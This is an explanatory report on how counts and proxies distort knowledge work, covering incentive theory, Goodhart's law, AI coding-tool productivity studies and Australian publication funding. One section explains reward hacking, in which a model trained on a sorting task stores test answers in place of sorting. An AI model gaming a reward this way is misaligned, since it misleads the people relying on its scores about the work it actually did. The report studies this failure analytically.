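# Measuring the quality of knowledge work, and what it teaches about specifying objectives for AI

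## Volume, quality and proxies: the basic concepts

Knowledge work is work whose product is mainly information, judgement or design, such as a research paper, a diagnosis, a computer program or a legal opinion. Employers, research funders and companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do knowledge work all need ways to tell good work from bad. Most begin by counting outputs such as papers and programs, because this is easy. Economists have spent decades studying what happens when pay depends on a count, and AI developers face a version of the same problem when they write the scoring rules their systems learn from.

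At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, the number of accounts rose while the work got worse. The bank rewarded its branch managers for selling existing customers more products, and it checked their figures daily. As it tightened its sales goals, some managers began opening accounts without their customers' knowledge. Bonuses rose with the number of accounts, but the new accounts sat empty. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) puts the bank's profit from them at $2.6 million. The bank

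incurred $185 million in penalties, lost thousands of employees and its chief executive, and suffered damage to its reputation that Holmström considers by far the largest cost. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports him saying that people in such cases are not evil, but that their employers expect so much that they feel they must manufacture results to keep their jobs.

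### Why knowledge work has no standard unit

Wells Fargo could tell live accounts from empty ones by checking. Hospitals and research departments have a harder time judging their work, because people there may disagree about what it is for. *Knowledge-Worker Productivity*, by the management writer Peter Drucker (1999), centres on this problem. In manual work, he argues, the task is already settled, and the only question is how best to do it. On a car assembly line, a chassis and a wheel arrive together, and the worker puts the wheel on. A nurse has no such cue, except in an emergency, and must decide whether to sit with a patient or fill in forms. Counting either activity is of little use until someone has decided what nurses are there to do. When one hospital asked its nurses, some answered "patient care" and others "satisfying the physicians".

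Drucker's comparison of two pharmaceutical research departments shows why knowledge work has no common unit of output. One department worked steadily on small, predictable improvements to existing products. The other pursued breakthroughs and accepted the failures that came with them. Their own managers and outside analysts considered both fairly successful. The cautious department would score better on completed projects and the bold one on breakthroughs, so choosing what to count means choosing between two views of what a research department should do.

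In most knowledge work, Drucker wrote, quality is "the essence of the output". On a production line it is a minimum standard, and the factory rejects whatever falls below it and counts the rest. The number of pupils in a classroom doesn't show how good the teacher is, and a medical laboratory that runs many invalid tests has produced very little. Drucker conceded that people mostly judge such quality rather than measure it, with exceptions such as patients' survival rates in dangerous operations. But he thought that measuring quality was less difficult than agreeing on what the task is.

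His own best example only half supports that ranking, because measuring the work was still hard after everyone had agreed on the task. In the early 1920s the American telephone company AT&T took about five years to see that its repairmen's task was to create a satisfied customer rather than to install and mend telephones. It then took several more years to find out whether they had done so. The company first sent supervisors to inspect every twentieth or thirtieth job, which annoyed repairmen and customers alike. Next it defined quality as the absence of complaints, but found that only extremely unhappy customers complained. In the end the repairman telephoned the customer a week or ten days after the job to ask whether the work was satisfactory.

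The AT&T story illustrates most of the terms used in the rest of this report. An *output count* is a tally of units produced, whatever their worth, such as repair visits, papers published or lines of code written. *Quality* is how well a piece of work serves its intended purpose, as informed people would judge it with enough time and evidence. Few organisations can judge every piece of work that thoroughly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. The number of complaints was a proxy for satisfaction, and an output count becomes a proxy when someone treats it as a sign of quality. The *grader* is the person, test or AI model that assigns the score; at AT&T, customers replaced supervisors as the graders. *Distortion* is the degree to which actions that raise the proxy differ from actions that raise the value wanted. For example, a repairman who talked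 customers out of complaining would have improved AT&T's figures without improving its telephone service.

### A worker with two tasks

Economists long modelled incentive pay as if a job had only one dimension, usually called effort. In these models, paying more for results produced more effort, and the only drawback was that results depend partly on luck, so strong incentives exposed the worker to risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) instead modelled a worker with several tasks, where pay for results also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Its examples include factory workers who must produce a high volume of good-quality output when only the volume is easy to measure, and teachers whose pay depends on pupils' scores in basic skills.

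The model has three steps. First, the employer announces a pay rule, which consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of whatever it can measure. Second, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing the pay against the burden of the work. Third, the employer receives the value those efforts produce, which may depend on things it cannot measure. The employer can foresee how the worker will respond to each rule, so it picks the one that produces the most value after subtracting the worker's burden.

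A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. An analyst divides working time between "volume" effort, which produces one report per hour, and "care" effort, which goes into checking and thinking. The value to the employer is the hours of volume effort multiplied by the hours of care effort. The analyst is content to work 10 hours in total, but each hour beyond that is harder to bear than the last. The burden of working *t* hours is ½(*t* − 10)².

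On a fixed wage, the analyst works the 10 hours and, since the pay favours neither task, follows the employer's wishes and splits the time equally. The employer gets 5 reports and a value of 5 × 5 = 25. Suppose the employer then adds a piece rate of 2 per report. An hour of volume earns 2, an hour of care earns nothing, and both are equally tiring, so the analyst spends every hour on volume. The analyst stops at 12 hours, when the pay for another hour would only just make up for the effort. The count rises from 5 to 12, but the value falls to 12 × 0 = 0, and the employer also pays 24 in piece rates. A smaller rate would not have helped, because even at a hundredth of a unit per report, volume pays slightly better than care and the analyst still spends all the time on it.

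This drastic result depends on strong assumptions. First, effort on one task must displace effort on the other. If volume and care drew on separate reserves of energy, with 5 hours spent on each, the same piece rate would raise the volume hours to 7 and leave the care hours at 5, and the value would rise to 35. Second, reports written without care must be worthless. If value were volume plus care, moving from 10 mixed hours to 12 hours of volume would have raised it from 10 to 12. The example also needs an analyst who does some work without extra pay and divides it as the employer would like. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge this, writing that people may enjoy working up to some limit and that incentives are only necessary beyond it. A reader who thinks that salaried staff do nothing unless paid by results will not accept the starting value of 25.

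Given those assumptions, Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best pay rule of the form "fixed sum plus rate" is a fixed wage with no incentive pay, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They offer this as an explanation of why homeowners seldom write a bonus for finishing on time into remodelling contracts, even though delays are common and miserable, while commercial clients often do. Commercial clients can specify and check quality standards, but homeowners mostly cannot, so a contractor racing for the bonus would save time by being less courteous and paying less attention to detail.

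Between full displacement and none, the answer is a matter of degree. Suppose the employer can measure volume exactly and care not at all. The best rate to pay on volume is then

rate = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what an extra unit of volume and of care are worth to the employer. The fraction gives the amount of care that the worker drops for each extra unit of volume: *C*₁₂ is how much harder care becomes as volume effort grows, and *C*₂₂ how much harder it becomes as care effort itself grows. The rate is therefore the value of the extra volume less the value of the care it pushes out. It can reach zero even though volume is valuable and the measure of it is perfect. If the two kinds of effort help one another, *C*₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for volume than volume alone is worth.

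This is what economists mean when they say that weak incentives can be best. Holmström's lecture explains that an employer can encourage quality either by paying for measured quality, however poor the measure, or by paying less for quantity, so that the worker gives up less income by attending to quality. Holmström and Milgrom observe that a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that the employer can use strong incentives where they do no harm. Chaigneau (2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers who already lean towards the poorly measured part of the job, because it can then offer strong incentives for the well-measured part without fear that they will neglect the rest. Many firms also add a supervisor's subjective evaluation to whatever they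 can count.

The evidence for the basic mechanism is reasonably good. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written to explain Holmström's prize, cites a field experiment in Chinese factories by Hong and colleagues in which a piece-rate bonus raised output and lowered quality. In another experiment, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the test, but there was little sign that they taught the subject more or better. But piece rates do work in narrow jobs. When an American car-glass company moved its fitters from fixed pay to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the increase came from the average fitter doing more, and the rest from more productive people joining the company. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, accepts that result but remarks that few jobs are as narrowly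 defined and easily monitored as fitting windscreens.

### Distortion as an angle

The two-task example treats a measure as either covering care or missing it. Most real measures cover some of what matters, in the wrong proportions, and it helps to be able to say how wrong. The economist George Baker supplied a way to do this, which Gibbons sets out for a worker with two possible actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The value of the work is

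*y* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂,

and the measured performance is

*p* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂,

each plus some random noise. The weights *f* = (*f*₁, *f*₂) describe what the employer wants and the weights *g* = (*g*₁, *g*₂) what the measure picks up. The worker gets a salary plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of *p*, and bears an effort cost of ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂².

The worker raises each action until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns, which gives *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂. So the measure alone fixes the mix of actions, and the bonus only sets how much of that mix the employer gets. Surplus, meaning value minus effort cost, comes to *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|², where *f*·*g* = *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂ and the bars denote the length of a vector. The bonus that makes it largest is

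*b* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|² = (|*f*| / |*g*|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *f* and *g* drawn as arrows. Putting that bonus back into the formula gives a surplus of ½|*f*|²cos²θ. An employer who could simply choose the actions would set them equal to *f* and get ½|*f*|². The best attainable share of the ideal is therefore cos²θ.

Take *f* = (3, 4), so that the second action matters somewhat more, and a measure that records only the first, *g* = (1, 0). The arrow *f* has length 5 and cos θ is 3/5. The best bonus is 3, the worker supplies 3 units of the first action and none of the second, and the surplus is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. The ideal is 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. Even the best possible bonus on this measure secures 36 percent of what the work could have yielded. Other measures of the same job do better or worse:

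| Measured weights *g* | Angle to *f* = (3, 4) | Best bonus | Actions the worker takes | Surplus | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0° | 1 | (3, 4) | 12.5 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 8° | 3.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | 12.25 | 98% |
| (0, 1) | 37° | 4 | (0, 4) | 8 | 64% |
| (1, 0) | 53° | 3 | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 36% |
| (4, −3) | 90° | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% |

In the (1, 1) row, a crude measure that weights both actions equally loses only 2 percent, even though the true weights are 3 and 4. Leaving an action out loses far more than weighting it imprecisely. The length of *g* makes no difference, because a tenfold increase in the measure can be offset by cutting the bonus to a tenth.

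These shares assume that the employer has set the best bonus, and a larger one reduces the surplus. With *g* = (1, 0), raising the bonus from 3 to 6 eliminates the surplus, and raising it to 8 makes it negative, because the worker then puts more effort into the action than it is worth. The same arithmetic applies to outright manipulation. Holmström considers a job in which only the first action has value but both raise the measure, so that *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1), and he treats Wells Fargo's shell accounts as an example of the second action. With the quadratic cost used here, the best attainable share in this case is one half.

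Gibbons points out that this version is limited because, in its formula, doing more of one action does not make the other more tiring, so one cannot displace the other in the way that drove the analyst's care to zero. The 36 percent arises only because the measure omits the second action. In a job where the actions also compete for time, a bonus can destroy value that the worker would have supplied without one.

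### Noise, and Goodhart's law

A measure can also be bad because it is noisy: luck, mood or a small sample moves it up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with the work. Noise and distortion are separate faults. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, who use Baker's angle as their measure of distortion, give a formula in which each has its own place. The best bonus for a worker who dislikes risk is

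*b* = |*f*||*g*| cos θ / (|*g*|² + *r*σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the measure and *r* the strength of the dislike. Distortion shrinks the top of the fraction and noise swells the bottom. Either one is a reason for a smaller bonus.

Averaging many independent readings reduces noise but not distortion. In the example with *f* = (3, 4) and *g* = (1, 0), suppose that *r*σ² equals 1. The best surplus, after allowing for the worker's dislike of risk, falls from 4.5 to 2.25. Averaging a hundred readings raises it to about 4.46, but more readings can't raise it above 4.5 because none of them measures the second action. Similarly, if a hundred examiners all ignore an essay's argument, their marks will agree closely but won't reflect the quality of the argument.

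A measure can correlate highly with value and still be a poor target. Gibbons, following Baker, gives the example of a company's accounting earnings and its share price. The two may move together because booms and recessions affect both, but a manager whose bonus depends on earnings can raise them by neglecting the long-term work that the share price also reflects. Whether a measure makes a good target depends on what people do once they are rewarded for raising it, and records from before the bonus may not show that at all.

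Central bankers ran into this in the 1970s, when they set targets for the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary total that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the totals chosen as targets had broken down worst. Charles Goodhart, who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version that most people now quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from a 1997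 article on audit in British universities and, as McIntyre (2000) notes, followed an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin.

Strathern's sentence is more general and more absolute than Goodhart's. Goodhart described a tendency, and he was writing about a relationship between two quantities rather than a single measure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the relationship may have been real and still have depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

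The analyst's reports show how a real pattern can fail. Suppose everyone in an office earns a fixed wage and divides their time evenly between volume and care. Those who write 4 reports produce a value of 16, those who write 5 produce 25, and those who write 6 produce 36. Anyone studying the records would find that the count predicts value perfectly, and might reasonably propose paying people per report. By the old pattern, 12 reports should be worth 144, but under the piece rate they are worth nothing. The pattern depended on people dividing their time evenly, and the piece rate gave them a reason to stop.

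Goodhart also noticed that people who announce a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation by the people under them so that they can claim success. Pressure can also arise without an explicit bonus. Kaarbøe and Olsen argue that even if a school system leaves standardised test scores out of teachers' pay, hoping to keep the scores informative, a teacher may still teach to the test because he or she expects good scores to bring a later pay rise or a better class.

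### Reward functions and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains AI models using scores, which play the role that pay plays in the examples above. The developers give the model a task, such as a question to answer or a program to write, and the model produces an output, often several. A *reward function* then gives each output a score. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. As this repeats over many tasks, the average score goes up. The score may come from a fixed rule, a set of automatic tests, a human rater or another AI model.

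The developers' intentions affect this process only through the score and any separate limits they place on how far the model may change. Suppose they want the model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the reward is the share of ten test lists that the program sorts correctly. A program that really sorts scores ten out of ten, but so does one that stores the ten right answers and looks them up. Because both earn the same reward, training will strengthen the lookup trick if the model happens on it more often. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what the score was meant to stand for. It can happen without the model intending any deceit.

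Noise and distortion also affect training differently. If a grader makes random mistakes, favouring a worse answer as often as a better one, the mistakes largely cancel out over many examples and mainly slow learning. If a grader consistently gives extra credit for a confident tone, the errors add up, and the model learns to sound more confident whether or not its answers improve. Researchers have proved results similar to Holmström and Milgrom's for reward functions that leave out part of what people want. Nobody can detect the fault from the score alone, since the program that sorts and the program that looks up answers both get ten out of ten. To tell them apart, someone has to test them on lists outside the original ten or read the code.

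## Software: a company that set out to double merged code changes

Managers could count the lines of code programmers wrote long before they could agree on what made code good. Early in 1982 the managers of Apple's Lisa computer project began asking each engineer to report the number of lines they wrote every week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the machine's graphics software, making it about six times faster and some 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2,000 on the form. His colleague Andy Hertzfeld, who later published the story, recalls that the managers soon stopped asking Atkinson to fill it in. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1988 that lines of code should be counted as spent rather than produced. Somebody has to read, test and repair every line. The count also depends on the programming language. A task that takes one page in a concise language may take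 ten in another, so a team that switches to the concise one appears to slow down.

Teams later turned to larger units. A programmer saves work in small bundles called commits and, when some are ready, opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to the project's shared code. Colleagues review it, may ask for corrections, and then merge it. A merged pull request is harder to pad than a line count, because somebody else usually has to accept it. But a pull request that fixes a spelling mistake counts the same as one that adds a payment system. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, finds the same fault with counts of features, bugs and the "story points" that many teams use to estimate the size of a task. Shore defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, so working faster raises it only if the software is worth having.

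### The order and what followed

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The email named merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure of progress. The company, which sells customer-support software to other businesses, paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

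They compared each developer's monthly count of pull requests before and after first using an AI tool, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing developers who used AI with those who did not would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more prolific. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while such colleagues rise by 10 percent. Without AI the developer would presumably have reached 22, so the estimated effect is 26/22, an increase of about 18 percent. The method works only if the developer would otherwise have followed the same path as those colleagues. The counts of future adopters support this assumption, since they showed no upward trend before the developers started using AI.

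The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The email's measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers' idle months, rose slightly more, to 2.3 times its earlier level.

The order had little immediate effect, with a change of at most about 10 percent tied to its date. A developer's count of merged changes rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, kept rising with further use, and had roughly doubled after nine months. A stricter comparison, which compares each developer only with colleagues in the same calendar month, puts the total gain by April 2026 at about one and a half times. The gap between the two figures depends on how much of the company-wide surge in early 2026 one credits to AI.

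It is unclear why the gain grew with use. Developers may have learned to work with the tools, but the models were also improving, and people who produce more code will accumulate more AI-written code in any case. He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of three new models by looking for jumps after their release dates. They found jumps, but also one just as large in August 2025, before any of the three came out.

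### Were developers just gaming the count?

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. This suggests that developers did not double the count in the easiest way, by splitting each pull request in two. At the usage levels of April 2026, pull requests for new features had increased by an estimated factor of 2.1 and those for bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all types together, so the extra work was not mainly routine upkeep.

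Longer hours explain a small part of the increase. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside their normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. He and colleagues attribute at most a fifth of the gain to extra days. Even that is probably an overestimate, because every additional pull request leaves a timestamp that makes its author look busier.

The timing is also evidence against gaming. Everyone faced the same target from the same day, but each developer's merged changes began to rise when that developer adopted AI. This comparison would miss anyone who started splitting pull requests in the same month they adopted AI, but the sizes of the pull requests make that an unlikely explanation for most of the increase.

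All this makes it likely that developers really were producing more code, but it doesn't show that the code did more. Lines per pull request rose while the number of files stayed the same, which might mean only that AI writes longer code. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, so they could not count the features that reached customers. They also sorted pull requests largely by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

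### The reviewers

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many pull requests to read.

The company coped mainly by having AI review more of the code. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Human review also became less thorough. He and colleagues call a review substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment, and a silent approval if the reviewer just clicked to accept. Substantive reviews fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests. Silent approvals held steady at about half of a much larger total, so their number grew a great deal. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull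 requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before.

Reviewers had twice as many changes to review and commented on no more of them than before, so it is hard to believe they were still reading each one as closely. Silent approval alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a good reviewer may read a sound change closely and have nothing to add. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found something similar in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and the number of human review comments per line fell.

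None of this affected the figure the company had chosen to track. Each merged pull request added one to the total, whether a colleague had studied it for an hour or approved it with little scrutiny.

### Why steady merge and revert rates are weak evidence

He and colleagues looked for a drop in quality and found none. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

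The merge rate would be informative if reviewers had kept the same standard throughout, but this company had changed its review process. An invented example shows how a steady rate can hide a rise in faulty code. Suppose that developers propose 100 changes, of which 15 are faulty, and careful reviewers reject 10 of the faulty ones. They merge 90 changes, including 5 faulty ones. Later the developers propose 200 changes, of which 45 are faulty, and hurried reviewers reject 20 of the faulty ones. They merge 180 changes, including 25 faulty ones. The merge rate is 90 percent both times, but the share of merged changes that are faulty rises from under 6 percent to almost 14 percent.

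Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after merging. If lax review had let in a lot of broken code, more reverts should have followed. But a revert happens only if someone notices the fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change rather than patch it. Code that works today but is hard to modify next year rarely leads to a revert. Dividing this month's reverts by this month's merged changes also makes the revert rate look low when volume is climbing quickly, because those reverts undo changes from an earlier, smaller batch.

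He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after a pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project if the pull request was labelled as AI-written. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the most likely explanation is that these authors were busier in general.

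The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out problems that emerge more slowly, such as defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. They are also cautious about the main result, because nobody assigned AI use at random and the estimated jump at adoption ranges from about 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method. One method's estimate could be due to chance. The setting was also unusually favourable, because the company was keen on AI, paid for as much of it as people wanted, and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The researchers suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

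### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) uses a measure closer to finished work. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and compares each firm before and after it adopted AI tools. With AI agents, which carry out whole coding tasks with little supervision, lines of code rose by 30 percent, pull requests by 23 percent and commits by 20 percent. Chen and Stratton then counted completed projects and resolved issues, which are tasks that a firm closes once the code for them is in use. Both rose slightly, but the increases could have been chance, and the estimates ruled out a rise in output of more than 12 percent. These counts would miss real progress if the tasks had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

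A November revision, which uses data from 655 firms up to August 2026, is more favourable to AI. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the software blogger Woodruff (2026) reports the revision's figures as increases of 44 percent in lines of code, 36 percent in pull requests and 13.7 percent in resolved issues, the last of borderline significance. Finished work therefore probably increased, but only about a third as much as code.

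Chen and Stratton attribute the gap mainly to review. In the revision, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56 percent, and comments per change rose by 39 percent. Adding reviewers is difficult because 83 percent of reviews came from people who already knew the code, and newcomers need time to learn it.

These firms seem to have responded very differently from the one that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers at that company commented on a smaller share of changes, while reviewers at these firms took longer and commented more. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams end up rubber-stamping AI-written code, but withdrew the claim after reading the revision. The first company's target may explain the difference, but that company also used AI unusually heavily, so one company is not enough to tell. Woodruff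 adds that firms which pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

Uncounted work may explain some of the missing output. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, suggested in January 2026 that engineers may have spent the time they saved on extra testing, more thorough reviews or clearing up old code. It also suggested that firms might be too early in their use of AI for the benefits to show.

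Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and measured several stages of their work. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of how much each kind of output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer.

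| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Interactive agents appear to make developers more than eight times as productive when output is measured in lines of code, but only a fifth more productive when it is measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that wordy AI code inflates the top rows, but this cannot explain why commits rose five times as much as releases. They think human work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, holds back the later stages. They estimate that extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

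According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), writing and testing code takes up roughly 25 to 35 percent of software development. The rest is review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out what people want. Even if AI made writing and testing code instant, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast if the rest stayed the same.

Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data cannot distinguish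 between these explanations. App stores also don't include the software that companies write for other businesses or for themselves, which is mostly what He and colleagues, and Chen and Stratton, studied.

The gain also grew with use. Among developers who took up Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect fell and then levelled off for months before rising sharply when a better model, Opus 4.5, arrived. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute most of the growth to the models rather than to practice.

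### Did the count fail?

The developers appear to have met their targets by writing more code, in larger pieces, for features and fixes that somebody presumably wanted, whereas Wells Fargo's staff met theirs by opening accounts that nobody used. Most of the direct tests suggest that the count of merged pull requests kept a good deal of its meaning under pressure, contrary to what Goodhart's law would predict. On balance, merged pull requests worked well as a measure of coding activity.

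The chief technology officer, though, had asked for productivity to double, not pull requests. Chen and Stratton's figures suggest that a large rise in pull requests can go with a much smaller rise in finished work, and nobody has shown whether that happened at this company. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, but it was more than ten times the earlier cost per pull request, and it excludes reviewers' time.

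Review suffered much as the analyst's work did in the piece-rate example, except that here the lost care was partly other people's. An author who opens another pull request raises the count and makes work for a colleague, whose careful reading does not add to the count. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of dividing such tasks between people would not help much, because each piece of measured work creates unmeasured work for somebody else. The increase in code might have made review less thorough even without a target, so the count's clearest failing is that managers could not tell from it that review was getting worse.

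He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside the target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without a human reading them. This would probably have exposed the problem sooner. But reviewers could easily meet a target for coverage alone by approving changes without comment, and could meet a target for comments by writing pointless ones.

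### What teams measure instead

Many software teams use measures developed by DORA, a research programme at Google, including how often a team puts new code into use, how long a change takes to get there, and what share of changes cause a failure. Measuring speed and stability together makes it harder for a team to look good by rushing out broken code. The DORA measures also reveal congestion that a count of pull requests can miss. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes individual gains from AI that did not measurably improve these figures for the organisation as a whole. An article from the publisher O'Reilly cites similar data from CircleCI, whose service tests and builds code automatically. Developers were very active in the separate copies of the code where they work on new features, but the flow of changes into the main version was flat or falling.

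Delivery times can mislead too, as they did at the company with the doubling target. In 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours or more for the slowest tenth of its merged pull requests. It then fell, which would look like a recovery on a dashboard. But among pull requests that received a substantive human review, the equivalent figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure had improved because more changes were skipping that kind of review. Woodruff warns that approval times fall whether managers make changes easier to understand or let more of them through unread. Even accurate delivery figures don't measure whether the software was worth building.

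The SPACE framework, which Nicole Forsgren and colleagues published in 2021, is named for the five dimensions it covers: satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Forsgren and colleagues advise teams to track several of these at once. Pull requests fall under activity. A team that also surveyed its developers might have learned well before anything broke that reviewers were overwhelmed. The framework does not specify how to weigh one dimension against another, so if activity doubles while satisfaction drops, managers still have to decide whether that is progress. Some researchers point out that both DORA and SPACE assume that humans write the code, and they want future measures to show where human effort goes when AI writes most of it.

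A third approach is to measure how hard the software is to change. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, calls this the cost of change and estimates it mainly from the share of effort that goes into things customers would willingly pay for, such as new features, rather than bug fixes, incidents and manual releases. If that share falls, earlier haste may have made the software harder to change. As a vice-president of engineering, Shore had managers note twice a week what each team was working on, and doubled the share over three years. The figures were so noisy that trends took three to six months to appear, and Shore needed a year to feel confident that the improvement would last. A company that doubles its output in ten months could do a lot of damage to its software before this measure clearly showed it.

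A rough application of Shore's idea to the company with the doubling target gives a less favorable result than the count did. Its developers had been opening about four bug fixes for every eight new features, and the estimated increases imply about five for every eight at the usage levels of April 2026. The change might mean that AI-written code needed more repair, or that developers finally had time to fix old bugs. Pull requests are also a poor measure of effort, so the change in the ratio warrants a closer look but doesn't support a conclusion by itself.

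None of these measures shows whether anyone understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly at organisations that build advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. Such an audit would catch a silent approval by someone who had not read the change, but only if the auditors happened to pick that change. Audits would also take time from experienced engineers, who already have too little of it, and a team that explained its work well could pass even if nobody needed what it had built.

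## Research: counting papers and judging them

In 1995 the Australian government began paying its universities partly by the number of papers they published. The money came from the research portion of their grants, about 5 percent of the total, which the government had distributed by formula since the early 1990s. The formula originally counted only the research income that universities won from outside sources. Under the new version, universities received the same amount for an article in any journal that used peer review, in which other specialists assess a manuscript before publication.

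Linda Butler, a research-policy analyst at the Australian National University, calculates in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004) that one journal article was worth 761 Australian dollars to its university in 1996 and 1,089 in 2000. These sums are small compared with the cost of research, but Butler notes in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, that had earned it.

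### Where the extra papers went

Butler used the Science Citation Index, a database of papers in established science journals and the later papers that cite them. Australia's share of the world's papers in such journals rose from 2.2 to nearly 2.8 percent during the 1990s, according to Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, and much of the growth came from universities. To see where the extra papers appeared, Butler ranked the journals by average citations per paper and divided them into four groups. The table shows how Australian universities' share of the papers in each group changed before and after they began reporting their publications in 1993.

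| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

The universities' share of the least cited journals doubled after hardly moving in the 1980s. Their share of the third quarter was already growing, so the policy can explain only part of the 55 percent.

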